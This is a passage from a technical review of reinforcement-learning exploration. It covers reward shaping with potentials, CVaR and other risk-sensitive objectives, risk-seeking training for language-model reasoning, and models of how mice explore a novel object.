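Many common algorithms don't plan for their own learning. Lidayan and colleagues model them as *certainty-equivalent* agents, which choose the best fixed policy under their current beliefs and reconsider it only after learning something.

At the door, such an agent never looks first, because it assumes that it would do the same thing whatever it saw. It opens the door if p is below 0.5 and stays otherwise. This makes it too bold at p = 0.4, where it earns 12 on average but would earn 14.4 by looking first. It is too timid at p = 0.7, earning 10 when looking first would earn 11.7 on average.

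Lidayan and colleagues propose that exploration bonuses and other added rewards help by correcting the agent's misjudgements of two values. The *value of information* is how much better the agent can do from its current physical state because of what it has learned. The *value of opportunity* is how much that state would be worth under the agent's original beliefs.

| Added reward | Misjudgement it can correct | How it can fail |
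|---|---|---|
| A bonus for novelty or prediction errors | The agent undervalues information | It keeps watching a television that teaches it nothing useful |
| A bonus for getting closer to a goal | The agent undervalues places near a goal it hasn't reached | It stays nearby to collect more bonuses |
| A penalty for surprise or for overstretching a robot's joints | The agent overvalues risky states before its first accident | It avoids harmless surprises |

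The last row shows how a danger term could help an agent that maximises ordinary reward. A driverless taxi may not initially know that erratic drivers are dangerous. It could learn this by crashing, but a penalty for unpredictable surroundings could keep it away from such drivers before it crashes. Lidayan and colleagues point out that such knowledge can be hard to build into a neural network before training, while a penalty is easy to add. But the penalty has to match the real danger. If it also covered the changing adverts in Times Square, the taxi would take needless detours to avoid them.

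*Empowerment*, the reward for having influence over future observations, can correct both kinds of misjudgement. It encourages the agent to try a variety of actions, but also to avoid situations where its actions would no longer have predictable effects. In earlier experiments that Lidayan and colleagues discuss, it led agents to hide in a small corner from predators and to build barriers against flowing lava.

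A penalty can even help an agent whose beliefs are correct but which doesn't plan for its own learning. If the certainty-equivalent agent gets a bonus of 2 for finding out what is behind the door, it looks when p = 0.7, where it was previously too timid. When p = 0.4, it still opens the door immediately, because opening earns the same bonus as looking. If the designer also adds a penalty of 4 for opening, the agent looks first at both values of p and then opens the door if it sees a good room, though the Bayes-optimal agent needs neither the bonus nor the penalty.

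The risk is that an agent may pursue the added reward at the expense of the real one. To prevent this, Lidayan and colleagues base the added reward on a *potential*, φ, which is a score for everything the agent has experienced so far. At each step, the agent gets

γφ(history after the step) − φ(history before the step)

Over an endless run with a bounded potential, these amounts cancel out except for the starting potential, which the agent can't change. Earlier, an agent that valued each bit of information at 3 opened a door with p = 0.6 that it should have left shut. If the potential is instead 3 for each bit learned, opening the door gives the agent about 2.6 immediately. It then loses about 0.29 at every later step, and these losses cancel the gain exactly, so the agent leaves the door shut.

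Lidayan and colleagues prove that only added rewards of this form are guaranteed to leave the Bayes-optimal plan unchanged in every BAMDP. For ordinary learning in episodes, they prove that a bounded potential that never decreases eventually has almost no effect on which policy is best. In their Mountain Car test, a car given a plain bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal and collect more bonuses. A potential based on the furthest distance reached so far helped it learn to reach the goal sooner, on average over ten runs.

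These guarantees concern the best plan or the final policy, so they set no limit on accidents during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) also writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the relationship between how fast such rewards change and how stably the agent learns is unresolved.

The cancellation also limits what a danger penalty of this form can do. If the potential is 0 outside a trap and −5 inside it, the agent loses 4.5 on entering but gets back 0.5 at every later step, for a discounted total of 4.5. A short-sighted learner may avoid the trap because of the immediate loss. A Bayes-optimal agent with too low a value of p will open the door just as it would without the penalty. To change that choice, the designer has to correct the agent's prior or change the actual loss from the trap.

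## Exploration with a worst-outcomes objective

Besides correcting the prior or changing the loss, a designer can keep an agent out of a trap by changing its objective. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its average return, so a disaster with a 1% probability gets 1% of the weight. An agent that maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, gives the same disaster all the weight if α is 0.01.

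### Learning the whole spread of returns

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of a return of 0 and otherwise gives 10. Its average return is 9. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes is half 0s and half 10s, so the CVaR is 5. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth is all 0s, so the CVaR is 0.

An ordinary Q-value can't supply these figures, because it would be 9 for this action and also for one that always returned 9. *Distributional reinforcement learning* gets round this by learning the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. C51, one of the standard algorithms, divides the range of returns into equally spaced levels and stores a probability for each. It learns like this:

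1. The agent takes an action and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It looks up the stored returns for the best action in the next state, multiplies each by γ and adds the reward.
3. It shares the probability of each result between the two nearest levels.
4. It shifts the probabilities stored for the original action towards these new ones.

For example, suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next action is the one described above. The possible returns of 0 and 10 become 1 and 10. If the levels are 0, 5 and 10, the 10% probability at 1 is split into 8% at 0 and 2% at 5. To find the CVaR, the agent averages the levels from the lowest upwards until it has covered a fraction α of the probability.

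The reward is still a single number at each step, and nobody has to label outcomes as dangerous. But CVaR penalises any low return, whether or not it involves harm. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 12 and a gamble that returns 10 or 100 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the gamble has a CVaR of only 10, so the agent turns it down, although at worst it would get 2 less than the certain return.

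### Optimism about a cautious objective

An agent with a cautious objective still has to discover which actions are risky. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses optimism to speed this up. Its algorithm moves a probability of c/√n from the lowest returns to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c is a constant.

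For the action with a 10% chance of 0, if c is 0.5, the algorithm moves 0.05 of the probability after 100 tries, which raises the CVaR at α = 0.2 from 5 to 7.5. After 10,000 tries, it moves only 0.005, and the estimate is 5.25. But during the first 25 tries, it moves at least 0.1, so the agent's estimate includes no chance of getting 0.

The size of the shift comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a distribution estimated from samples is likely to be from the true one. For an agent that evaluates a fixed policy in a small environment, Keramati and colleagues prove that repeated updates with the shift still settle on a single answer and that, if c is large enough, the resulting CVaR estimates are very probably at least as high as the true ones at every α. They do not prove that the agent will find the best policy, or bound how long that would take.

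They tested the algorithm at α = 0.25 on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent decides when to replace a machine. At the last of 25 stages, replacing it costs about 10, while keeping it costs about 8 on average but varies much more. The best policy for average cost keeps the machine, and the best policy for CVaR replaces it. The algorithm quickly reached the best possible CVaR.

In the second task, the agent chose HIV drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. The researchers added noise to the drugs' effects, because without randomness the CVaR would equal the average. The optimistic agent learned much faster than agents that explored by sometimes acting at random.

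In the third, the agent chose insulin doses for simulated people with diabetes. The researchers tuned the algorithms on one patient and tested them on three others. They also counted the training episodes in which blood sugar became severely high or low:

| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

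The optimistic agent harmed its patients less often because it learned a good policy sooner and spent less time using bad ones, not because it explored carefully. Each patient also started afresh after every episode, so the effects of early mistakes did not carry over into later episodes.

The agent explores optimistically to learn a risk-averse policy. For an unopened door, n is 0, so the algorithm moves all of the probability to the highest return and the agent opens the door at any p and any α, as R-MAX does. Keramati and colleagues distinguish their aim from safe exploration and recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

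### Risk aversion while learning

An agent can be risk-averse from its first step if its CVaR objective covers all the reward it receives, including reward received while learning. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) does this by maximising the CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the agent's beliefs are part of the state.

An agent's total return can be low because the environment is bad (epistemic uncertainty) or because the agent has bad luck in a good environment (aleatoric uncertainty). Rigter and colleagues give the example of an automated taxi facing unknown traffic conditions and possibly a run of red lights. The worst journeys combine heavy traffic with red lights, so the taxi has to guard against both.

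They prove that maximising CVaR is equivalent to maximising the average return against an imaginary opponent who can make any complete history up to 1/α times as likely, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. In the first example, α is 0.2, so the opponent can multiply the 10% chance of 0 by five, raising it to 50%. The average becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, the CVaR calculated earlier.

The opponent has one budget for both kinds of uncertainty, a combined factor of 5. If it doubles the probability of a bad environment, it can multiply the probability of bad luck there by at most 2.5.

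The algorithm, RA-BAMCP, adds this opponent to the BAMCP planner from the previous section. In each simulation, the agent picks an action, the opponent adjusts the outcome probabilities, within the limits of its remaining budget, and the program draws an outcome. The opponent can choose from infinitely many adjustments, so the program tries a few and uses the results to estimate which others might be worse for the agent.

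This makes planning slower. Unlike BAMCP, RA-BAMCP has to update the agent's beliefs at each new point in the search, because it must compute the probabilities before the opponent can change them. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm therefore can't use complicated priors and doesn't scale well.

The tests used a betting game and a driving task. In the game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, without knowing its chance of winning. In the driving task, the agent crosses a city with four types of road whose speeds it has to learn. The table gives the average results over 2,000 runs and the averages for the worst 20% and worst 3% of runs.

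| Planner | Betting: all runs | Worst 20% | Worst 3% | Driving: all runs | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP (maximises the average) | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

At α = 0.03, the agent keeps its 10 units and bets almost nothing, although its expected win rate is about 91%. A slower method, which took over two hours to solve the game, did the same. In the driving task, another competing method did slightly better than RA-BAMCP at α = 0.03, averaging 23.9 in the worst 3% of runs, but did worse at α = 0.2.

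One rival planner shows why the two kinds of uncertainty need to stay separate. It averaged all the possible games into one and then maximised CVaR. In the averaged game, every bet has a 9.1% chance of losing, so the chance of losing the first two is about 0.8%. Under the actual prior, an agent that loses its first bet has probably met an unfavourable game and has a 55% chance of losing again, so the chance of losing the first two is about 5%. The planner underestimated this risk, and its worst 3% of runs all ended with nothing.

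These tests drew every game and city from the agent's own prior, so they don't show how well CVaR protects an agent whose beliefs are wrong.

### The door with a worst-outcomes objective

Suppose the agent at the door assigns a 20% probability to a trap. If it looks first, it gets 18 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2. For any α of at least 0.2, the worst outcomes include every case with a trap, so the CVaR of looking is 18 − 1.8/α. The CVaR of opening the door immediately is 20 − 4/α.

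| α | Stay | Look first | Open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14.4 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10.8 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The agent looks first if α is above 0.225 and stays in its room if α is lower. At α = 0.2, for example, it considers only the cases in which there is a trap, so it doesn't take a step to look, much like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. This is a little absurd, since it can lose at most 1 by looking.

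The values for α = 0.25 match those for an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent at p = 0.8, because the imaginary opponent can multiply the probability of a trap by 1/α. The CVaR agent therefore acts like an average-maximising agent that believes the probability is p/α, capped at 1. Someone watching the agent at the door couldn't tell whether it had a cautious objective or a pessimistic prior.

With enough experience, the two agents would start to behave differently. Suppose both study records of 10,000 similar doors and find that 20% of them hid traps. The agent that started with a pessimistic prior of 80% would lower its estimate to about 20%. The CVaR agent already believed 20% and would keep acting as if it were 80%, because data can't change α.

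### When a cautious agent abandons its plan

At the door, the outcome is certain once the agent has looked. In longer problems, an agent that maximises CVaR may make a plan and later choose not to follow it. This is called *time inconsistency*, and *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a small example.

An agent with α = 0.1 takes an action that gives a return of 2 with probability 90% and otherwise leads to state B. In B, it can take 0 for certain or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

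Before it starts, the agent prefers to gamble if it reaches B. The worst 10% of outcomes are exactly the cases in which it gets there, and the gamble averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. But if the agent applies α = 0.1 again once it is in B, it considers only the worst tenth of the gamble, which is −2, so it takes the 0 instead.

There are three ways of applying CVaR over time:

- *Fixed* CVaR applies the same α in each new state to all the returns that could follow. The agent changes its mind in B.
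- *Precommitted* CVaR judges everything from the starting point. The agent adjusts α as it goes, raising it after bad luck and lowering it after good luck. In B, α rises from 0.1 to 1, so the agent maximises its average return there and gambles as planned.
- *Nested* CVaR works backwards from the end. It calculates the CVaR of the last step, treats the result as the value of that state, calculates the CVaR of the step before, and so on. The agent's choices are consistent because it has already allowed for its later caution.

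Rigter and colleagues use the precommitted form. Keramati and colleagues' agent applies the same α in every state, so it uses the fixed form and might depart from its original plan.

Nested CVaR can be far more cautious than the other two. Gagne and Dayan extend their example to include a loss of 5 that occurs only if four events, each with a probability of 10%, happen in a row. The chance of this loss is 1 in 10,000, but a nested agent with α = 0.1 would still accept a certain loss of 4 rather than risk it.

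Under precommitted CVaR, the imaginary opponent can multiply the probability of the whole sequence by 10, which raises it to 1 in 1,000. Under nested CVaR, the opponent gets a new budget at every step, so it can multiply the probability of each event by 10, which makes the loss certain.

The three forms also led to different behaviour in a small grid world. The agent starts at the top left and can leave on the right for a reward of 3 or on the left for a reward of −2. Each move may drop it down a row, and falling off the bottom gives a reward of −15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to drop it. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent always heads right, even from the bottom row. The fixed agent sets out to the right but turns back if it drops a row. The nested agent leaves on the left straight away.

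Aversion to uncertainty can also look like a habit. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a game in which the chances of reward slowly changed. A model with CVaR fitted slightly better on average than one without it, but it fitted better for only 40.2% of the people. Many in that 40.2% had an estimated α below 0.2.

In a simulation of a simpler choice, option A stopped giving rewards and the agent could switch to a less familiar option B. An agent with α = 1 switched on trial 10, while more cautious agents with α = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13, respectively. The cautious agents learned just as fast but were less sure about B. Someone who ignored risk aversion might conclude that they learned slowly or tended to repeat their choices.

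### Caution that fades with experience

All of these agents use a cautious objective permanently, but a designer may want caution only while the agent knows little about its environment. In May 2026, Song, Wang and Zhou proposed an algorithm that starts cautious and later encourages exploration (*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*).

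The agent's beliefs give a range of estimates for the average value of the states an action leads to. The agent uses a *quantile* of this range rather than its middle. The quantile is the level that the true value falls below with probability α. A low quantile makes the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, and a high one makes it optimistic.

Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The 10% quantile is about 7.4 and the 90% quantile is about 12.6. With 100 times as much data, the standard deviation would be about 0.2 and the quantiles about 9.7 and 10.3. The choice of α therefore matters less as the agent learns. Song and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the effect of α shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

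This kind of caution applies only to epistemic uncertainty, because each estimate is already an average over chance events. If the agent knows that a gamble pays 0 or 20 with equal odds, every quantile estimate is 10.

The algorithm divides the agent's experience into rounds of random length and replans at the start of each. In round k, it sets the quantile for each action in each state to

α = 1 − δ × r × ln(2k)/√k

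or to a chosen minimum, if that is higher. Here r is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, divided by the average for all state-action pairs (untried pairs count as one try). The constant δ controls how cautious the agent is. With δ = 1 and a minimum of 0.2, the quantiles are:

| Round | Action tried an average number of times | Action tried a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|
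| 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The agent is therefore cautious early on about actions with a typical amount of experience, but it can already be optimistic about neglected ones. This is almost the reverse of neophobia. In the first round, when every action is untried, r is 1 and the quantile is 0.31 for all of them, so the agent is cautious about every action. This period may be short, but a larger δ would extend it.

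Song and colleagues prove that the agent's total regret, averaged over its prior on environments, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. This holds whether they compare the agent with the best policy for the true environment or with the best cautious policy. Both comparisons start from the states the agent reaches, so an agent in a trap accumulates no further regret, as with R-MAX.

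The experiments used two kinds of test, with 100 runs of each algorithm. In RiverSwim, the agent can collect a tiny reward near its starting point or move along a chain of states to a much larger one. With ten states in the chain, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start. The new algorithm reached the far end more often and had less regret than a version of Thompson sampling.

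The second test used a frozen lake with a shortcut that led to a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The new algorithm again had less regret than Thompson sampling, and so did the agents with fixed quantiles. A quantile of 0.3 generally worked better than the less cautious 0.5, but 0.1, the most cautious of the three, could be worse than 0.3.

An agent in one of these holes has a 20% chance of getting out at each step, so it escapes after five steps on average. The holes are not traps, and Song and colleagues distinguish their work from safe exploration. The distinction matters in the door example. If the agent believes there is a 20% chance of a trap, any quantile above 0.2 gives the unopened door a value of 20. The quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, whereas CVaR averages them. As the agent gains experience elsewhere, r for the unopened door falls towards 0 and its quantile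 rises towards 1. The agent will therefore eventually open the door unless it is certain that there is a trap, much like the agents that must try everything.

### Seeking risk to widen a search

Where failure does little harm, a designer may want the opposite of CVaR. Developers often train language models to reason by having a model write several answers to a maths problem, checking them, and making the correct ones more likely. A wrong answer does no damage. But training can concentrate the model on a few familiar kinds of solution. The model then improves at *pass@1*, the chance that a single answer is correct, while *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, stalls or falls.

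Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with

(1/β) × log(average of e^(βr))

where r is the reward and β sets the attitude to risk. When β is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. A large positive β brings it close to the best reward, and a large negative β brings it close to the worst. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.10 with β near 0, 0.25 with β = 2, 0.71 with β = 8 and 0.01 with β = −8.

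A positive β makes the model learn more from rare successes and less from rare failures. If one of 16 answers is correct, ordinary training gives that answer a weight of 0.94, while β = 2 gives it 2.14. If one of 16 is wrong, β = 2 reduces the weight against it from 0.94 to 0.43. This suits searching for a proof, where one success is enough, but it would be a bad way to train an insulin pump, where a rare failure can harm the patient.

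Jiang and colleagues first tried the idea on 100 levers, with an agent that began by strongly favouring a lever worth 0.6. The agent switched to the best lever, worth 1.0, when β was 4 or more, but never when it was lower. Very large values of β slowed learning.

They then trained five language models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of maths problems. Compared with the standard method, pass@32 rose by about 4 percentage points on average, and pass@1 stayed about the same or improved. In one 7-billion-parameter model, pass@32 rose from 45.3% to 48.3% and pass@1 from 26.6% to 28.6%.

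The same model improved on hard problems but became slightly less reliable on easy ones. About 8% of the problems that it never solved after standard training became solvable some of the time, while 3% went from sometimes solved to never solved. However, 3% went from always solved to usually solved, and only 1% went from usually to always. Two of the other models still did worse than their untrained versions when allowed very many attempts. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best solutions were too different from anything those models already did.

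Other work rewards the model directly for the best of several attempts. *RSPO* (2025) extends this aim from answers that are either right or wrong to answers with graded scores. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that using pass@k as the reward kept improving pass@k without lowering pass@1.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a toy problem to show how the number of attempts changes how much risk an agent should take. The reward rises as a guess approaches 1 and drops to zero if the guess goes over 1. An agent with a single attempt should leave a wider margin below 1 than an agent with many, which can accept more failures because only its best guess counts.

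## Mice and an unfamiliar object

At the door, an agent with a pessimistic prior and an agent with a cautious objective made the same choices. Researchers have the same difficulty telling these two sources of caution apart in real animals. Two teams have tried to explain why, in the same group of 26 mice, some grew bold around a strange object while others stayed wary, and they attribute the caution to different causes.

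### The experiment

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let mice explore a 60 cm by 60 cm arena for 25 minutes a day. The arena was empty for the first two days. The researchers then taped a Lego toy or a rubber dog toy near one corner and kept it there for at least four more daily sessions, without pairing it with any reward or punishment.

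An overhead camera filmed the mice, and software tracked the nose, the ears and the base of the tail. The researchers counted a visit, or *bout*, whenever the nose or tail came within 7 cm of the object's centre. In a *tail-behind* bout, the nose stayed closer to the object than the tail did, which the researchers interpret as a mouse assessing the risk. In a *tail-exposed* bout, the tail was closer at some point, which they interpret as a mouse engaging with the object.

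In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached the object with their tails behind them. Only some later began to expose their tails. These differences lasted. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated strongly with its time there on the second day (r = 0.87) and the fourth (r = 0.66). It did not correlate with the time the mouse had spent in the same corner before the object was there, so the wariness wasn't simply a dislike of the corner.

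Another nine mice had already spent 30 minutes a day with their object in their home cages over several days. They also approached with the tail behind at first, but soon switched to tail-exposed visits and spent more time near the object than nine mice that had never seen it. Akiti and colleagues conclude that finding any object in an unexpected place is enough to make a mouse check for danger, and that an unfamiliar object also delays engagement.

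### A planner that imagines a predator

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, model each mouse as a Bayes-adaptive agent, which includes its beliefs in the state it uses for planning. Everywhere away from the object counts as a "nest". From the nest, the mouse can stay put or visit the object for two, three or four steps. Before each visit, it chooses whether to be cautious (tail behind) or confident (tail exposed).

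When planning, the mouse also imagines a predator that may detect it at the object, although the arena contains none. A detected mouse either escapes to the nest or dies, and it is more likely to die if it approached confidently. But a confident visit also gives it a larger bonus for exploring.

The *hazard function* gives the believed probability of detection for a visit of τ steps:

h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ)

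Each θ is the extra risk of one more step, and the first step carries no risk. If every θ is 0.25, the hazard is 0.25 for two steps, 0.44 for three and 0.58 for four.

The hazard resets when the mouse returns to the nest, as if the predator had forgotten the mouse. With these risks, two visits of two steps carry a total risk of 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, compared with 0.58 for one visit of four steps. The lower risk gives the modelled mouse a reason to come and go, as real mice do.

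### A bonus that drains and refills

Something also has to attract the mouse to the object. Shen and Dayan give it a pool of exploration bonus, G, which starts at G₀. Each step at the object pays the mouse a fraction ω of the pool and removes that amount. The pool also regains a fixed amount f at every step, up to its starting level, because the mouse forgets what it learned or suspects that the object has changed. After a step at the object, the pool is

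(1 − ω)G + f

For confident visits, ω is 1.1/G₀, and for cautious ones it is 89% of that. If G₀ is 10, the first confident step gives a bonus of 1.1. After ten such steps without refilling, the pool has fallen to 3.1 and the next step gives 0.34. If G₀ is 20, the first step still gives 1.1, but after ten steps the next one gives 0.62. A larger pool therefore keeps the mouse interested for longer without making the object more attractive at first.

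Once the pool is low, the mouse has to wait. Suppose G₀ is 10, the pool has fallen to 3, f is 0.2, and a confident visit is worth the risk only if its first step yields at least 0.4. The mouse then stays in the nest for four steps, until the pool reaches 3.8 and the first step would yield 0.42.

Shen and Dayan call this bonus a heuristic. A fully Bayesian mouse would be curious because of its beliefs about possible rewards at the object, but planning with those beliefs would be much harder. Planning in the model does give information some value, because learning that visits are safe lets the mouse collect more bonus later. But the planner looks at most five steps ahead, just enough for one full visit, so it can count little of the benefit to later visits. The mouse's caution therefore follows from its beliefs, while most of its curiosity comes from the added bonus.

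The mouse's objective, *nested* CVaR, can add more caution because it applies the worst-outcomes average afresh at every step. Suppose the mouse believes it has a 25% chance of being detected and that a detected mouse has a 40% chance of dying, which makes the risk of death 10%. With α = 0.5, the objective can double each probability, to 50% and 80%, so the mouse plans as if the risk of death were 40%.

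### How a mouse stays timid in a safe arena

The mouse's belief about each θ is a *Beta distribution* with parameters a and b, which act like counts of detections and uneventful tests, respectively. The mean is a/(a + b). Each uneventful test adds 1 to b, while a never changes because the arena has no predator.

Two hypothetical mice start with a mean of 0.25 for every step. The flexible mouse has a Beta(1, 3) belief, as if it had seen only four tests, and the stubborn mouse has a Beta(25, 75) belief, as if it had seen a hundred. The table gives their hazards before and after ten uneventful two-step visits, which test θ₂ but not θ₃ or θ₄.

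| Length of visit | Both mice before | Flexible mouse after | Stubborn mouse after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 3 steps | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 4 steps | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The short visits also make longer ones seem safer, because a mouse has to get through the second step to reach the third. Suppose each mouse will stay for three steps once it believes the hazard is 0.35 or less. The flexible mouse reaches that belief after four short visits, while the stubborn mouse needs 88. Shen and Dayan simulate 200 steps for each animal, enough for about 66 two-step visits at most, so the stubborn mouse never makes a longer visit.

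Short visits can't bring the three-step hazard below 0.25, because they never test the third step. A slightly more cautious mouse, one that required a hazard of 0.2 or less before staying longer, would therefore keep making short visits however long the experiment lasted.

The draining bonus makes this worse. The mouse accepts less risk as the object becomes less interesting, so it may lose interest while it is still afraid. Shen and Dayan call the result self-censoring. The mouse is like the foxes that stopped digging too soon, except that those foxes had found badgers and the mouse has had no bad experience.

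Timid mice in the model still return to the object occasionally because the bonus refills. Shen and Dayan predict that even the most timid mice will eventually approach confidently, since each visit gives them evidence that the object is safe, but this might take a very long time. Akiti and colleagues' experiment ended too early to test this prediction. The model also implies that forcing a timid mouse to stay near the object would speed up its learning.

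### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and Dayan divided each real mouse's record into phases, averaged the length and frequency of its visits in each phase, and sorted the mice into three groups:

- The 12 *brave* mice switched from cautious to confident visits, spent a lot of time at the object for a while and then spent less.
- The 5 *intermediate* mice also switched to confident visits, but their time at the object didn't decline afterwards.
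- The 9 *timid* mice never switched. They kept making cautious visits, usually less often as time went on.

The boundary between brave and intermediate mice is a little uncertain. Shen and Dayan report in their published exchange with reviewers that 8 of 11 brave mice passed a statistical test for the later decline. They write that classing the other three as intermediate would not have changed the results significantly. The article itself counts 12 brave mice in one place and 11 in another.

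They then fitted the model to each mouse separately. A program simulated the model with many different settings and kept the settings whose simulated visits came closest to the mouse's own. The fitted risk of the second step was similar in all three groups, averaging 0.28 for timid mice, 0.26 for intermediate mice and 0.22 for brave ones. This explains why every mouse began cautiously.

The groups differed more in their beliefs about longer visits. Compared with brave mice, timid mice had higher fitted risks for the third and fourth steps, less flexible beliefs and a lower α, which means more aversion to bad outcomes. Brave mice with a larger starting pool had a longer period of frequent visits, and those with a higher refill rate had shorter waits in the nest.

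The model leaves some behaviour unexplained. In the model, visits can only get longer, whereas a few real mice made shorter ones towards the end. It also poorly reproduces the behaviour of mice that jumped from two-step to four-step visits just as they became confident.

The nine mice with a familiar object behaved much like the bravest of the others, with eight brave and one intermediate. Compared with brave mice that faced a new object, they had lower and more certain fitted hazards, a smaller bonus pool and a higher α. The first two differences make sense, because a mouse that knows an object should expect less danger from it and have less to learn. The higher α is odd if α is a lasting trait, since meeting an object beforehand shouldn't change a mouse's general attitude to risk. Shen and Dayan say they can't tell whether this difference is real, because their data don't separate α from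 the hazard beliefs.

### Pessimism or risk aversion

Risk aversion and a higher believed chance of detection can make a mouse equally wary on a given visit. Suppose again that a mouse believes its chance of detection is 0.25 and a detected mouse's chance of dying is 0.4. With α = 0.8, the objective can multiply each probability by 1.25, so the mouse plans as if its risk of death were about 16%. A mouse with no risk aversion would plan with the same risk if it believed its chance of detection was 0.39.

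For every mouse, a high α with pessimistic beliefs fit the data about as well as a low α with more optimistic ones. The model has nine fitted settings for each mouse: six for the hazard beliefs, and one each for α, the starting pool and the refill rate. The fitting procedure compared the model with only five numbers for each brave mouse and four for each of the others, so it is not surprising that many combinations fit.

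Shen and Dayan also tried leaving out each source of caution in turn. When they set α to 1 for all the mice and varied only the hazard beliefs, the model fitted as well as before. When they gave all the mice the same hazard beliefs and varied only α, it couldn't reproduce the full range of behaviour. For example, some mice made confident visits of three steps but never four, which requires a specific fear of the fourth step. Lowering α in a mouse that makes four-step visits only delays its confident phase and eventually makes it timid.

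These results suggest that mice may not need a cautious objective. But Shen and Dayan describe the tests without showing the results, and the comparison favours the hazard beliefs because they have six adjustable settings and α is only one. The failure of α alone means that beliefs about particular steps matter in this model, but it doesn't rule out that risk aversion matters too.

More experience should separate the two, as it would for the agents at the door, but an arena with no danger is a poor place to test this. As a mouse's estimate of the chance of detection approaches zero, α has less to multiply, so a risk-averse mouse also becomes bold. A better test would include a small, constant risk, because only a risk-averse mouse would still hold back once it knew the risk. Shen and Dayan similarly argue that researchers would need to watch mice in a series of environments.

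### The reviewers' objections

Because of this overlap, one reviewer asked Shen and Dayan to tone down their claim about risk aversion. They now describe the brave mice only as "potentially more risk neutral".

Another reviewer considered the model a hypothesis about what goes on inside the mice, because the experiment was so simple that many explanations could fit. Shen and Dayan concede that a mouse might not plan at all, but instead follow ready-made habits that produce exactly the same behaviour. Asked about simpler models, they replied that removing any part of theirs except the CVaR objective makes some mice's behaviour hard to fit, and that they knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration to compare it with.

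The same reviewer questioned whether the mice found the arena harmless. Shen and Dayan answered that the mice spent much less time in the centre once the object appeared, so they were probably avoiding the object and not the arena. This answer isn't fully convincing, because an alarming object in one corner could also make a mouse warier of the whole arena.

### Threat as a starting value

Akiti and colleagues explain the same mice's behavior with a model that involves no planning. The mouse learns to predict threat by trial and error, much as other agents learn to predict reward. A new object starts with a positive threat value, which depends on the object's physical intensity rather than its novelty. As the mouse keeps approaching, this value spreads to the places just before the object, so the predicted threat there rises at first and then falls as nothing bad happens. The mouse investigates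 cautiously while it is uncertain, and engages once it is more than 95% confident that the threat is below a threshold. If the predicted threat rises above the threshold, the mouse avoids the object, stops learning and stays afraid.

The evidence for this account comes from the *tail of the striatum*, a region deep in the brain that receives the chemical messenger dopamine. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, had found that dopamine there responds strongly to new cues, then declines depending on what the cue predicts. Akiti and colleagues measured dopamine in 15 mice near a new object. Mice with stronger responses spent less time near it (r = −0.72). When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region, mice spent more time near the object and exposed their tails more often. These mice still kept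 their tails behind them at first, so this dopamine can't be the only source of early caution.

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum also promotes avoidance when mice seek rewards near a threatening moving object (*Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*).

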